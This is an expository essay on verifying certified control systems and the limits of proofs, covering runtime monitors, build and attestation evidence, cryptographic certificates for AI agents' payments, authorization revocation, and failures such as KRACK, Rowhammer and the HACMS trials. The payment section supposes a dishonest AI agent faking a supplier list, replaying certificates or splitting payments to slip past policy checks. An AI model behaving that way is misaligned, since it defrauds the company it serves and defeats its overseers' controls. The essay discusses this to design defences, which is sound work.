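Some neural certificates are too large to verify over the whole state space. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that verifies them during operation, and only for states the machine could soon reach. At each step, the monitor uses the measured state and the known limits on the controls to calculate a region containing every state the machine can reach within a fixed time. The monitor requires no information about how the controller works.

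If this region contains an unsafe state, the monitor searches between the machine and that state for the certificate's zero level, which should separate the two. It then checks the certificate's conditions on the parts of the zero level within reach. Each check is quick because the certificate is a ReLU network, which is linear on each part. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

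The machine keeps moving while the monitor calculates. Henzinger and colleagues prove that warnings come in time if every check takes less than one measurement interval and looks ahead by two intervals plus the time the fallback needs. The two intervals are needed because one passes during the check, and the result has to remain valid for another while the next check runs.

The method was tested on a model of a satellite that approaches another one and has to stay within a permitted region. The model has six state variables, and the control interval is 0.1 seconds. The baseline is SEEV, a tool that verifies the whole certificate before operation. The last two columns show how many of 323 runs from random starting states triggered a warning from the monitor.

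| Certificate network | Verification before operation | Warnings, 4-second lookahead | Warnings, 20-second lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | proved in 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | proved in 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | refuted in 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with the longest lookahead. This is encouraging, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time, which a low average doesn't guarantee. The published counts for the 8-layer network also leave out 17 of the 323 runs at the longest lookahead.

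A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though it might never have gone there. Henzinger and colleagues don't report how many of the runs with warnings would have become unsafe, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A shorter lookahead gives fewer warnings but leaves the fallback less time to act. The researchers acknowledge that the fallback may react too late if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region.

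### Planning the stop in advance

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, avoid some late alarms by making a safe stop part of every plan. Their planner, GeoDiff, is for robots that aren't round. A round robot takes up the same space whichever way it faces, but the corners of a rectangular one swing outwards when it turns. The checker accepts a plan only if it can confirm three things:

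- The robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles throughout.
- The robot can brake safely from every state in which the plan allows it to brake.
- Every position in which the robot might come to rest at the end lies inside the goal.

These conditions must hold for every tracking, braking and timing error within the stated limits. If the possible resting positions extend slightly beyond the goal, GeoDiff uses the failed check to calculate how far to shift the last part of the route, and the checker then rechecks the whole plan.

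Zheng and colleagues constructed 139 tasks from floor plans. A robot measuring 90 by 62 centimetres has to pass through a door, turn and stop within 5 centimetres of a target. With 15 seconds for each task, GeoDiff produced certificates for 61. A version that couldn't shift routes or reuse calculations produced 44. The most successful existing planner found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 led to certificates. Some of the other routes may have failed because Zheng and colleagues had to convert them into movements their checker supports. A task without a certificate may still have a safe solution that GeoDiff didn't find in time.

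In separate simulations, a program that followed routes from certified plans collided twice in 710 runs, while a conventional navigation system collided 36 times in 710 runs. Both of the route-following program's collisions occurred in the same task, with disturbances added. The guarantee didn't apply to this program because it didn't carry out the certified movements exactly. The checker itself has no machine-checked proof.

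### When the fallback isn't safe

A false alarm is harmless only if the fallback is harmless. Sudden braking on a clear motorway endangers the cars behind, and Jackson and colleagues point out that handing control to a person is also a problem because people become less vigilant when they only supervise. Certified Control adds another source of false alarms, because the monitor stops the car even on a clear road if a bug keeps the controller from producing good evidence.

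Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable in most cases, but they mention the Ariane 5 rocket that failed after an arithmetic error shut down its guidance system. Nobody knows whether the flight would have succeeded if the software had ignored the error, but shutting down was clearly not a safe fallback in flight.

A monitor can also share a faulty sensor with the controller. A signature proves which sensor produced a reading, but not that the reading is correct. ModelPlex can miss such faults too. If a sensor overstates every distance by 5 metres, the changes between readings are still right, so every step fits the model. The car then starts to brake at a true distance of 35 metres when it needs 40. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor, with the controller only directing where it looks. This would keep the monitor simple, though fog could still affect both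 sensors.

Whether a safe fallback exists depends on the task. In one of Sha's examples, a patient presses a button to get a dose of painkiller from a pump. The patient is the unverified controller, and the pump can prevent an overdose by refusing a dose. A delivery robot can usually stop, but Zheng and colleagues note that withholding a new command keeps a robot safe only if it can still stop safely from its current state. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be able to fly it.

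Stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, so before a car reaches the tracks, the monitor has to check that the fallback can drive it off the other side, and let it enter only if so. If engineers can't find a fallback that works from even one state of a task, the recovery region is empty, and a Simplex monitor would never let the unverified controller start.

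## How does an outsider know that a certificate matches the system in use?

The owner of a delivery robot may have a valid certificate for its controller and still not know whether it covers the program on the robot. The manufacturer may have proved an earlier version, the compiler may have changed the program's behaviour, or a technician may have installed a different program. A remote service is even harder to inspect because the customer never sees the machine. An outsider needs evidence for four links to connect a proof with something the system did.

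| Link | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| Proved model to source code | A proof that the code does only what the model allows |
| Source code to binary (the machine code) | A verified compiler or a reproducible build |
| Binary to deployed device | A fingerprint of the program, signed by the device's hardware |
| Deployed device to logged action | Signed logs or a cryptographic proof of the computation |

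### From a proved model to machine code

VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues used to run ModelPlex monitors on a robot, covers the first two links. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle at distance d, moving at a speed of at most V and choosing its speed at least every ε seconds. Braking is instantaneous in the model, so the robot may drive whenever d is at least εV, the farthest it can travel before it next chooses a speed. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, that distance is 5.5 cm.

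KeYmaera X proves this rule safe for real numbers, which have unlimited precision. VeriPhy replaces each number with two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. If a result doesn't fit into 32 bits, the bound becomes infinite instead of wrapping around, as the one-byte counter did in the summing program. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown. For example, if the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, it is unknown whether d is at least 5.5 cm, and the robot stops. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the integer version of a formula gives "true", the original formula is true.

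The CakeML compiler then produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors. The compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the machine code behaves like the source program, except that it may run out of memory. Together, these proofs show that the robot stays safe as long as the monitor reports no departure from the model, the program has enough memory, and the sensors and motors work as described.

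The chain uses three proof assistants, and an outsider has to trust some of the connections between them. Bohrer and colleagues translated definitions from one assistant to another by hand, and their proof checker accepts the results of an arithmetic solver without checking them. They also assume that the unverified driving software can't write to the monitor's memory.

The largest assumption concerns the hardware. The verified program calls six external functions that the user has to write, for tasks such as reading the sensors and setting the motors. About 150 lines of formal specification describe what these functions must do, including that the sensor function must return the true values. The robot's laser sensor was off by up to 3 cm and detected about 94% of obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues kept a margin of about 3 cm for such errors, but their theorem about the compiled program assumes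 exact readings. In the tests, the fallback stopped the robot about 2.6 cm from the obstacle.

According to WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the group has since supported a wider range of models. *HELIX* (2026) concerns verified compilation of control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers use.

### From source code to the binary

Most software isn't built with a verified compiler, but an outsider can still check whether a binary was built from published source code. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short number, its hash, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. If a manufacturer publishes the hash of the approved binary, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and see whether the two files are identical. A signature on the hash shows who published it. But neither shows which source code the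 binary came from, so checking that takes a further step.

If a build is reproducible, an outsider can check that the binary in use came from the given source code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. The outsider compiles the source and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the binary in use. Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into the binary.

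A careful buyer wants both a reproducible build and a verified compiler. A reproducible build doesn't show that the compiler is correct, because if a compiler bug removes a safety check, everyone who repeats the build gets the same faulty binary. A verified compiler rules out that bug, but its proof doesn't show that anyone installed its output.

Whether builds are reproducible depends mostly on how much effort people have put into making them so. In May 2026, the Linux distribution Debian began to keep new packages out of its testing version if nobody can reproduce them (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of builds for the next release already passed. The results are much worse for Docker images, which package a program with its surrounding software. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) reports that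 2.7% of the builds it tested were identical without any changes, while 78.7% still differed in content after the researchers had removed common causes of variation.

A manufacturer could also show an auditor one binary and send customers another. A public log of hashes makes this harder, because everyone can compare what they received with the same list. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes such a log for published modules in the programming language Go. It also reports that Andrew Ayer independently rebuilt more than 2,672 versions of Go's own tools and that all of them matched.

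### From the binary to the device

An outsider who can't copy the binary from a device has to rely on the device's own report. A compromised device could report the right hash, so some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware calculates a hash of the program's initial code and data, called the measurement, and signs it with a key specific to that hardware. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with a trusted reference. This procedure, called remote attestation, shows that a genuine processor loaded that code, provided nobody has extracted the key or broken the isolation.

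An outsider can learn little about the source code from the measurement unless the build is reproducible. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments. For 88 of them, the developers hadn't published the source code, a reference to compare it with, or both. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27 on their own and reproduced the measurement for 10, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. The paper reports 91% of deployments as not reproducible, mostly because material was missing rather than because an attempt failed, but a customer can't check the code in either case.

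In interviews with 12 developers, 10 said they didn't prioritise or consider reproducibility. Some programs also contained secret data, which nobody outside the project can reproduce.

A matching measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If the program later reads a configuration file, the outsider needs separate evidence about that file. Attestation could show that the robot's processor runs the VeriPhy binary, but somebody has to inspect the robot to confirm that this processor controls the motors and that the distance sensor points forwards.

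### After an update

Any change to a binary changes its hash, so the old reference no longer matches. This warns the outsider that something is different, but not how much of the evidence is out of date. For a VeriPhy robot, this depends on the change:

- New driving software needs no new safety proof, as in the Simplex design.
- A different top speed or decision interval needs no new proof either, because the theorem holds for all non-negative V and ε. But somebody has to measure whether the robot really makes its decisions within the new interval.
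- A new sensor driver leaves the proof valid, while the old tests of the sensor readings no longer count as evidence.
- A new model of the robot's motion, for example with gradual braking, needs a new proof and a new monitor.

After an update fixes a flaw, the old binary still has a valid signature, and a device that runs it can still produce a genuine attestation. The outsider therefore has to keep a list of acceptable measurements and remove the old binary's measurement from it.

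Evidence about old versions also becomes harder to check. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined Android apps whose builds had once been reproducible. Of the versions the researchers could still rebuild, 94% came out identical, but the older a version was, the less often they could rebuild it. A robot may be in use for many years, so its manufacturer should archive the compiler and libraries with the proof.

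### Proving that a computation took place

Attestation requires trust in the processor's maker. Cryptographers have developed another way to show that a program gave a particular output. The prover runs the program and produces a proof, and the verifier checks the proof without running the program again. The proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check even for a long computation. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

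A typical system works like this:

1. A compiler turns the program's rules into polynomial equations.
2. The prover runs the program and records the intermediate values in a table, which satisfies the equations only if every step is correct.
3. The prover encodes the table as polynomials and sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the polynomials without revealing them.
4. The verifier picks a random point. The prover sends the polynomials' values at that point, with evidence that they match the commitment.
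5. The verifier checks the equations at that point.

One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree n agree at most at n points. If the degree is a million and the verifier picks from 2^128 numbers, a false equation passes with probability below 1 in 10^32. In practice, the prover usually calculates the "random" point from a hash of the commitment, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. To keep the table secret, the prover mixes random numbers into the polynomials before committing to them. The verifier still sees the claim, including any public inputs and outputs.

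This guarantee is slightly weaker than soundness in the strict sense, since a false claim has a tiny chance of passing. It also assumes that nobody can break the commitment.

The prover does most of the computation. Encoding every step of the program and committing to the result commonly takes thousands of times as much computation as running the program, or more, although the figure varies widely between systems and programs. Proving a short policy check may still be practical, but proving everything a large neural network computes takes far more computation.

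### Certificates for the actions of AI agents

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes that AI agents attach succinct proofs to selected actions, such as payments. The receiving system would reject any action without a valid proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The idea resembles proof-carrying code, but the proof concerns a single action, so nobody has to analyse the agent's program.

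Gabbay works out one part of this, a translation from logic to polynomials. A true statement has the value 0 and a false one has a positive value. "s equals t" becomes (s − t)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Addition works for "and" because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. Gabbay states a theorem that the translation preserves the meaning of the logic, and illustrates it with small examples.

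The way a claim is written can greatly change the size of the table needed to prove it. For example, a proof about a^1000 needs a table with 1,001 columns if the rules multiply by a once per step, but 11 columns are enough if they use repeated squaring.

The translation can't run unchanged on every proof system. Many calculate modulo a prime number, where a sum of squares can be zero even if the squares are not. For instance, 1² + 2² is 0 modulo 5, so a false "and" would count as true. Gabbay names Zinc, which can work with integers, as a possible basis, and explains that a practical compiler would use a different form of the translation.

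The rest is a plan, as the paper presents no working prover and no experiment with an AI agent. Gabbay describes the cryptographic implementation as ongoing work and lists measuring the computing resources needed for proving as an open task.

### "This payment complied with policy P"

Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks a bank to pay supplier 42 the €480 on its invoice. Policy P allows a payment if it is at most €500, goes to an approved supplier (17 or 42) and equals the amount on an invoice. Gabbay's translation turns each condition into a number, and the payment complies if the numbers add up to 0. For the supplier condition, the number is (p − 17)² × (p − 42)², where p is the supplier's number. This is 0 for supplier 42 and 676 for supplier 43. The limit adds 0 if the payment is within it and 1 if not, and the invoice condition adds the square of the difference between the payment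 and the invoice amount. The total for this payment is 0, so it complies.

The agent sends the bank the payment order, an identifier for P, the public data and the proof. It also identifies the approved verification key and the proof system's settings. The invoice and the supplier list can stay secret.

But the proof shows only that some secret data exist for which P returns true. A dishonest agent could write its own supplier list with its own account on it. To prevent this, the company must sign a hash of the real list in advance, and P must require the secret list to have this hash. The invoice needs a supplier's signature for the same reason. The public data should also include a unique payment number so that the agent can't submit the same certificate twice.

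Even with these precautions, the proof shows only that P returned true on the recorded inputs. If the supplier signs an invoice for goods it never delivered, the payment still complies with P. P may also be inadequate. For example, an agent can split a €1,200 purchase into three compliant €400 payments with separate invoices. The company could add a monthly limit, but P would then need a record of the month's earlier payments. If each entry in this record contains the hash of the previous one, an outsider who has kept the latest hash can detect later changes to existing entries, but not a payment that nobody entered.

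Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the compiler is free of bugs. P is also simple enough that the bank can evaluate it directly, with less work than a proof takes, if it is allowed to see the invoice and the list. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra work when the inputs have to stay secret, and a succinct one when the check would take too long to repeat.

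### Withdrawing an agent's authorization

Suppose the company withdraws the agent's permission to pay. Even if it stops the agent's process and cancels the agent's password, a payment order already in the bank's queue can still go through. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for establishing that an old authorization can't cause any further actions.

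The company first records the withdrawal, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old authorization. Every system that carries out actions, such as the bank's payment gateway, then installs a fence that rejects new requests under that authorization. These systems send signed reports, which must list what they accepted before the fence and account for every message in transit. A verifier compares the reports with a list of all the systems the agent could reach. It returns "quiescent" if the old authorization can cause no further action, "not quiescent" if it finds unfinished work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, no matter how long it has waited.

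Zhu and Wang distinguish between what they proved, what they tested and what a signature can establish. They proved that, under nine assumptions, a positive result means the listed systems can take no further action under the old authorization. The assumptions include that the list is complete and that every fence works. The proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and their "certificate" is a signed record that a program checks, not a machine-checked proof.

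The tests covered 17 cases on a local system with simulated actions, and all had the expected outcome. A late action got through in both trials that only cancelled the task, and in the one trial that recorded the withdrawal without a fence. With the fence, the system rejected the late action. A separately written checker gave the same results in all 17 cases. It also rejected 44 altered records, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the hashes to match. These results show that the program follows the protocol in the cases its developers chose. The tests involved no real bank or payment, so they are not evidence that a bank's fence would work.

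A valid signature on a bank's report shows only that the bank made the statement. If a provider doesn't reveal its queue and has no fence, an outsider can't tell whether a payment is pending or the queue is empty. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can resolve such cases reliably, which is why theirs returns "indeterminate". If the list of systems, the policy or the software that connects a provider changes, the company has to record a new withdrawal and collect the evidence again.

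## How do certified systems fare in the real world?

The car from the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s, 42.8 metres from an obstacle. Its certified controller lets it accelerate at 2 m/s² for another 0.1-second cycle, because the proof assumes that the brakes can then slow it by at least 5 m/s². But the road is wet from rain, and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s².

- During the cycle, the car speeds up to 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s and covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres. That leaves 40.8 metres.
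- Braking at 2.5 m/s² over 40.8 metres takes 2 × 2.5 × 40.8 = 204 off the square of the speed.
- The square was 20.2² = 408, so 204 remains. The car hits the obstacle at √204 = 14.3 m/s, or 51 km/h.

With the assumed brakes, the same 40.8 metres would have reduced the squared speed by the full 408 m²/s², and the car would have stopped just in time. The proof is correct, but its theorem covers only cars that can brake at 5 m/s², and this car couldn't. With b = 2.5 m/s², the same formula requires 83.6 metres before the car may accelerate.

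Something similar happened in HACMS, a programme in which the US military research agency DARPA funded formally verified vehicle software and a team of attackers to test it. The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes how they could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its deceleration poorly.

### The attack on Wi-Fi's proved handshake

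When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and nobody published an attack on it for more than a decade. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) presented an attack, now called KRACK, that works against the standard itself.

Wi-Fi encryption combines the key with a packet number to produce a string of bits, the keystream, and flips each bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1. The phone must never use the same packet number twice with the same key, since that would repeat the keystream. The attack forces it to do so:

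1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key, starts numbering packets from the beginning and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone receives the third message a second time, installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

Suppose the keystream is 0110 and the phone uses it for two messages, 1011 and 0001. It transmits 1101 and 0111. An attacker who can guess the first message compares 1011 with 1101, works out the keystream and recovers the second message. A white paper also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the damage depends on the encryption method. With CCMP, an attacker can decrypt packets and use them to take over connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages. With TKIP or GCMP, the attacker can also forge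 Wi-Fi packets.

The 2005 theorem is still true. As Vanhoef points out, it states that the negotiated key is secret, and KRACK never reveals the key. The theorem did not require a device to install each key only once. The researchers wrote the proof by hand, but a proof assistant would also have accepted the theorem without that requirement.

Device makers could fix the flaw with a software update. Researchers later used the Tamarin prover to analyse the handshake in a model that includes repeated packet numbers. In the patched protocol, they found no attack on the key shared by phone and access point. The analysis took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard.

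### Bugs around proved programs

Even when a specification is adequate, the code around the proved program can also be faulty. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such faults in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the service can continue if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement.

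Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and returns spurious errors. They found 16 bugs.

| System | Lines of code | Code that connects to network and disk | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
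| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the bugs involve the proved code's assumptions about the network, the disk or memory. For example, Chapar's protocol assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. When Verdi saved its data, it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, and a crash in between destroyed both. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside them, so a client could insert extra commands.

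One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from the proved part. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. As with the one-byte counter in the summing program, the proof left out a limit of the real machine.

The worst bug in the tools could make IronFleet's proofs worthless. Its build program read only the verifier's first message, which gave the number of errors found, and missed a second message that reported a crash in the prover. After a crash, it would build an unverified program, even one containing the claim "false". IronFleet's own download included a prover with incompatible libraries, which crashed whenever it started.

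IronFleet's specification had a subtler bug. Servers often receive the same request twice, because a client that gets no answer sends it again. IronFleet's server executed each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, the program still passed verification. A bank that relied on the proof could have paid twice. IronFleet's developers confirmed the behaviour but didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't cover duplicate requests.

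Breaking a program on purpose to see whether its proof fails is a good way to test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues included this technique in a set of testing tools that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in implementing a protocol, although the researchers searched specifically for such mistakes in a study that took more than eight months. They also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems in practical use. Twelve concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, because a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it.

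The study warns against comparing bug totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. In a mailing-list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that verification should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. The study can't provide that comparison, but it does give good evidence that the proofs prevented the kind of bug they covered, at least in the three verified prototypes.

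Many companies use a protocol with a formal specification but don't prove that their own code follows it. The 2026 Antithesis post *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in such code and argues that the code is only as reliable as the assumptions of the person or language model that wrote it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest the same thing.

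AI-written proofs do not remove these weak points. Keel, the checker for Linux that AI systems helped to write, still depends on the surrounding Linux code to give it the right formula. Flaws in the tools are also more likely to be found when AI systems can search for them. The serious tool bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were all outside the verifier's core, but the Lean bugs of summer 2026 were in Lean's kernel itself, and an AI system helped find one of them.

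### Random tests of a verified compiler

Like CakeML, CompCert is a verified compiler, but it compiles C. Its proof applies only to source programs that avoid operations C leaves undefined. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it along with ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

Researchers built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version printed a different number from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, at some point produced wrong code without a warning.

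They found six such errors in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover. One involved the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert generated returned false. The front end had treated the signed comparison as unsigned, and an unsigned 32-bit number can't be negative, so −1 became 4,294,967,295.

Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model didn't include this limit. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

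The other compilers also had bugs in the stage that rewrites programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found none there in CompCert, whose developers had proved that stage correct. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case in which the new development version produced wrong code. It found such errors in every other compiler it tested.

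Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later tested two newer versions of CompCert with a million random programs each and again found no faults. GCC failed only once in the first million and never in the second, and LLVM's C compiler also had no failures in the second. By then, random tests showed almost no difference between the three compilers. The proof's advantage is that it also covers kinds of programs that Csmith doesn't generate. The 2011 version of Csmith, for instance, produced no programs with text strings or recursion.

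The proof still depends on other software. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists, among other things, the proof assistant Coq, the program that translates CompCert from Coq's language into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler. It cites an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. One let users prove "false" with a data type that had more than 255 variants, apparently because another counter was too small.

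Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would stumble on such a bug in a way that hides a compiler error and escapes testing. Their judgment is reasonable for developers who want a correct compiler, but it wouldn't apply to a supplier looking for a way to cheat.

### seL4 and its assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing outside a buffer. Later proofs show that one program can't change another's data without permission, and that seL4 can be set up so that programs in separate partitions can't learn each other's secrets.

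According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, the proof took 11 more, and improving the proof tools took another nine. The paper counts 480,000 lines of proof, more than twice the figure that Jackson and colleagues cite, presumably because the developers had kept adding proofs. CompCert took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest it took less work because it is much easier to state what a correct compiler does, and because a compiler consists of separate passes that people can prove one at a time.

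The proof didn't make seL4 slow. Sending a message between programs takes 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

seL4's developers also publish what they assume, which makes the kernel unusually easy to assess. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors this is no longer necessary, because a tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. Faults may still remain in the code that starts the kernel, in short passages of handwritten assembly code, and in the management of the processor's caches. People have reviewed these parts by hand.

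The hardware must also work as its manufacturer describes. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, adds that it must be free from tampering and run within its operating conditions. The proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets also relies on an assumption about side channels, which are ways information can leak that the model leaves out, such as through how long an operation takes. A user also has to check which proofs apply, since the seL4 project warns that not every property has been proved for every processor and configuration.

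### Hardware that departs from the model

Hardware can violate the assumptions behind a proof. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that a program can change memory it has no permission to write to. In the memory chips of most computers, reading the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 researchers at Google used it to take full control of a Linux computer.

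In the summing program, one flipped bit can change n from 300 to 812. If this happens after the program checks the range of n, the program reads past the end of its block, even though its certificate is valid and needs no assumption about the incoming message.

The second attack, Spectre, became public in 2018 and uses timing. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a test such as "is i less than n?" and carries on before the test finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. But by then it may have read cell 300, which the program never reads in the model, and used the value there to select which other memory to fetch. That memory is now in the processor's fast cache, and an attacker can work out the value by measuring which later reads are quick.

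Neither attack requires a bug in the program. Both rely on machine behaviour that the model omits, as do the attacks that exploit rounding in neural networks. A proof can include such behaviour if somebody describes it first, but nobody had a reason to model Rowhammer before its discovery.

### The HACMS trials

HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017, is the best-known attempt to test formally verified software against attackers. The attackers, called the Red Team, had full documentation and source code but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

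Before the researchers changed anything, the Red Team spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. For instance, it could take over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

The researchers replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines that they had written with formal methods. According to Fisher and colleagues, they proved three properties:

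- The software never misuses memory.
- It discards every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors.

The third is a carefully worded liveness property. The proof doesn't rule out jamming, which can stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. After another six weeks, the Red Team hadn't broken in.

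In the second, harder phase, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided it into two partitions. One held the critical software, and the other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera program. They did the same on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. The Red Team started with full control of the Linux partition, but in six weeks it couldn't get out of that partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, it attacked while the quadcopter was flying. The camera program failed completely, but the quadcopter kept flying. A safety pilot on the helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled.

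These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of the proofs. The researchers also restructured the quadcopter's software and added authentication, which it had lacked, and those changes alone would have produced some of the improvement. The partition test is the clearest evidence for proof, because seL4's theorem guarantees exactly this separation between partitions.

Draper Laboratory, which attacked the systems, gives a more reserved summary than Fisher and colleagues. It credits the final systems with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but lists three kinds of remaining weakness. The first is specifications that didn't match what people wanted. The poorly modelled brakes were one example, and another was an aircraft that could leave the area its software should have confined it to. Fisher and colleagues describe this confinement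 software as proved correct, and report a demonstration in which malware couldn't drive the helicopter out of its zone. Both accounts can be true if the software met an incomplete specification.

Communications were the second weakness, which is unsurprising because the programme had excluded much of the subject early on. The third was misuse of the tools. Non-expert users couldn't always tell what a tool had verified, and overestimated the guarantees they had.

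DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted tools from its HACMS programme. But progress has been slow. In 2025, 13 years after HACMS began, *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported plans for a trial on Reaper drones. The article claims that formal methods eliminate the need for debugging. The 16 bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study and the weaknesses left in HACMS's own vehicles contradict this.

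### The dispute over program verification

Philosophers and computer scientists debated the value of such proofs long before anyone could test them on a helicopter. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof convinces mathematicians only after colleagues have read it, discussed it and used its result. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to examine this way, and that a machine's approval couldn't replace that scrutiny.

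This prediction was largely wrong. Nobody needs to read 480,000 lines of proof about seL4, because a proof assistant checks every step. Readers can concentrate on the proof assistant's kernel, which thousands of other proofs also use. The results for CompCert and the three distributed systems suggest that proofs almost nobody has read can still prevent errors.

But the objection does apply to specifications, which no machine can approve. People overlooked the missing rule about installing keys for more than a decade. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap in IronFleet's specification wasn't obvious to them at first, even though they were looking for gaps. A specification needs the kind of scrutiny De Millo and colleagues described, from people who try to use it and complain when it doesn't fit.

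In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that verification is impossible in principle. He reasoned that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show what it will do. His article provoked angry letters, partly because many researchers felt he was attacking a claim they had never made. Hoare, for example, had acknowledged in 1969 that his proofs depended on how the machine behaves.

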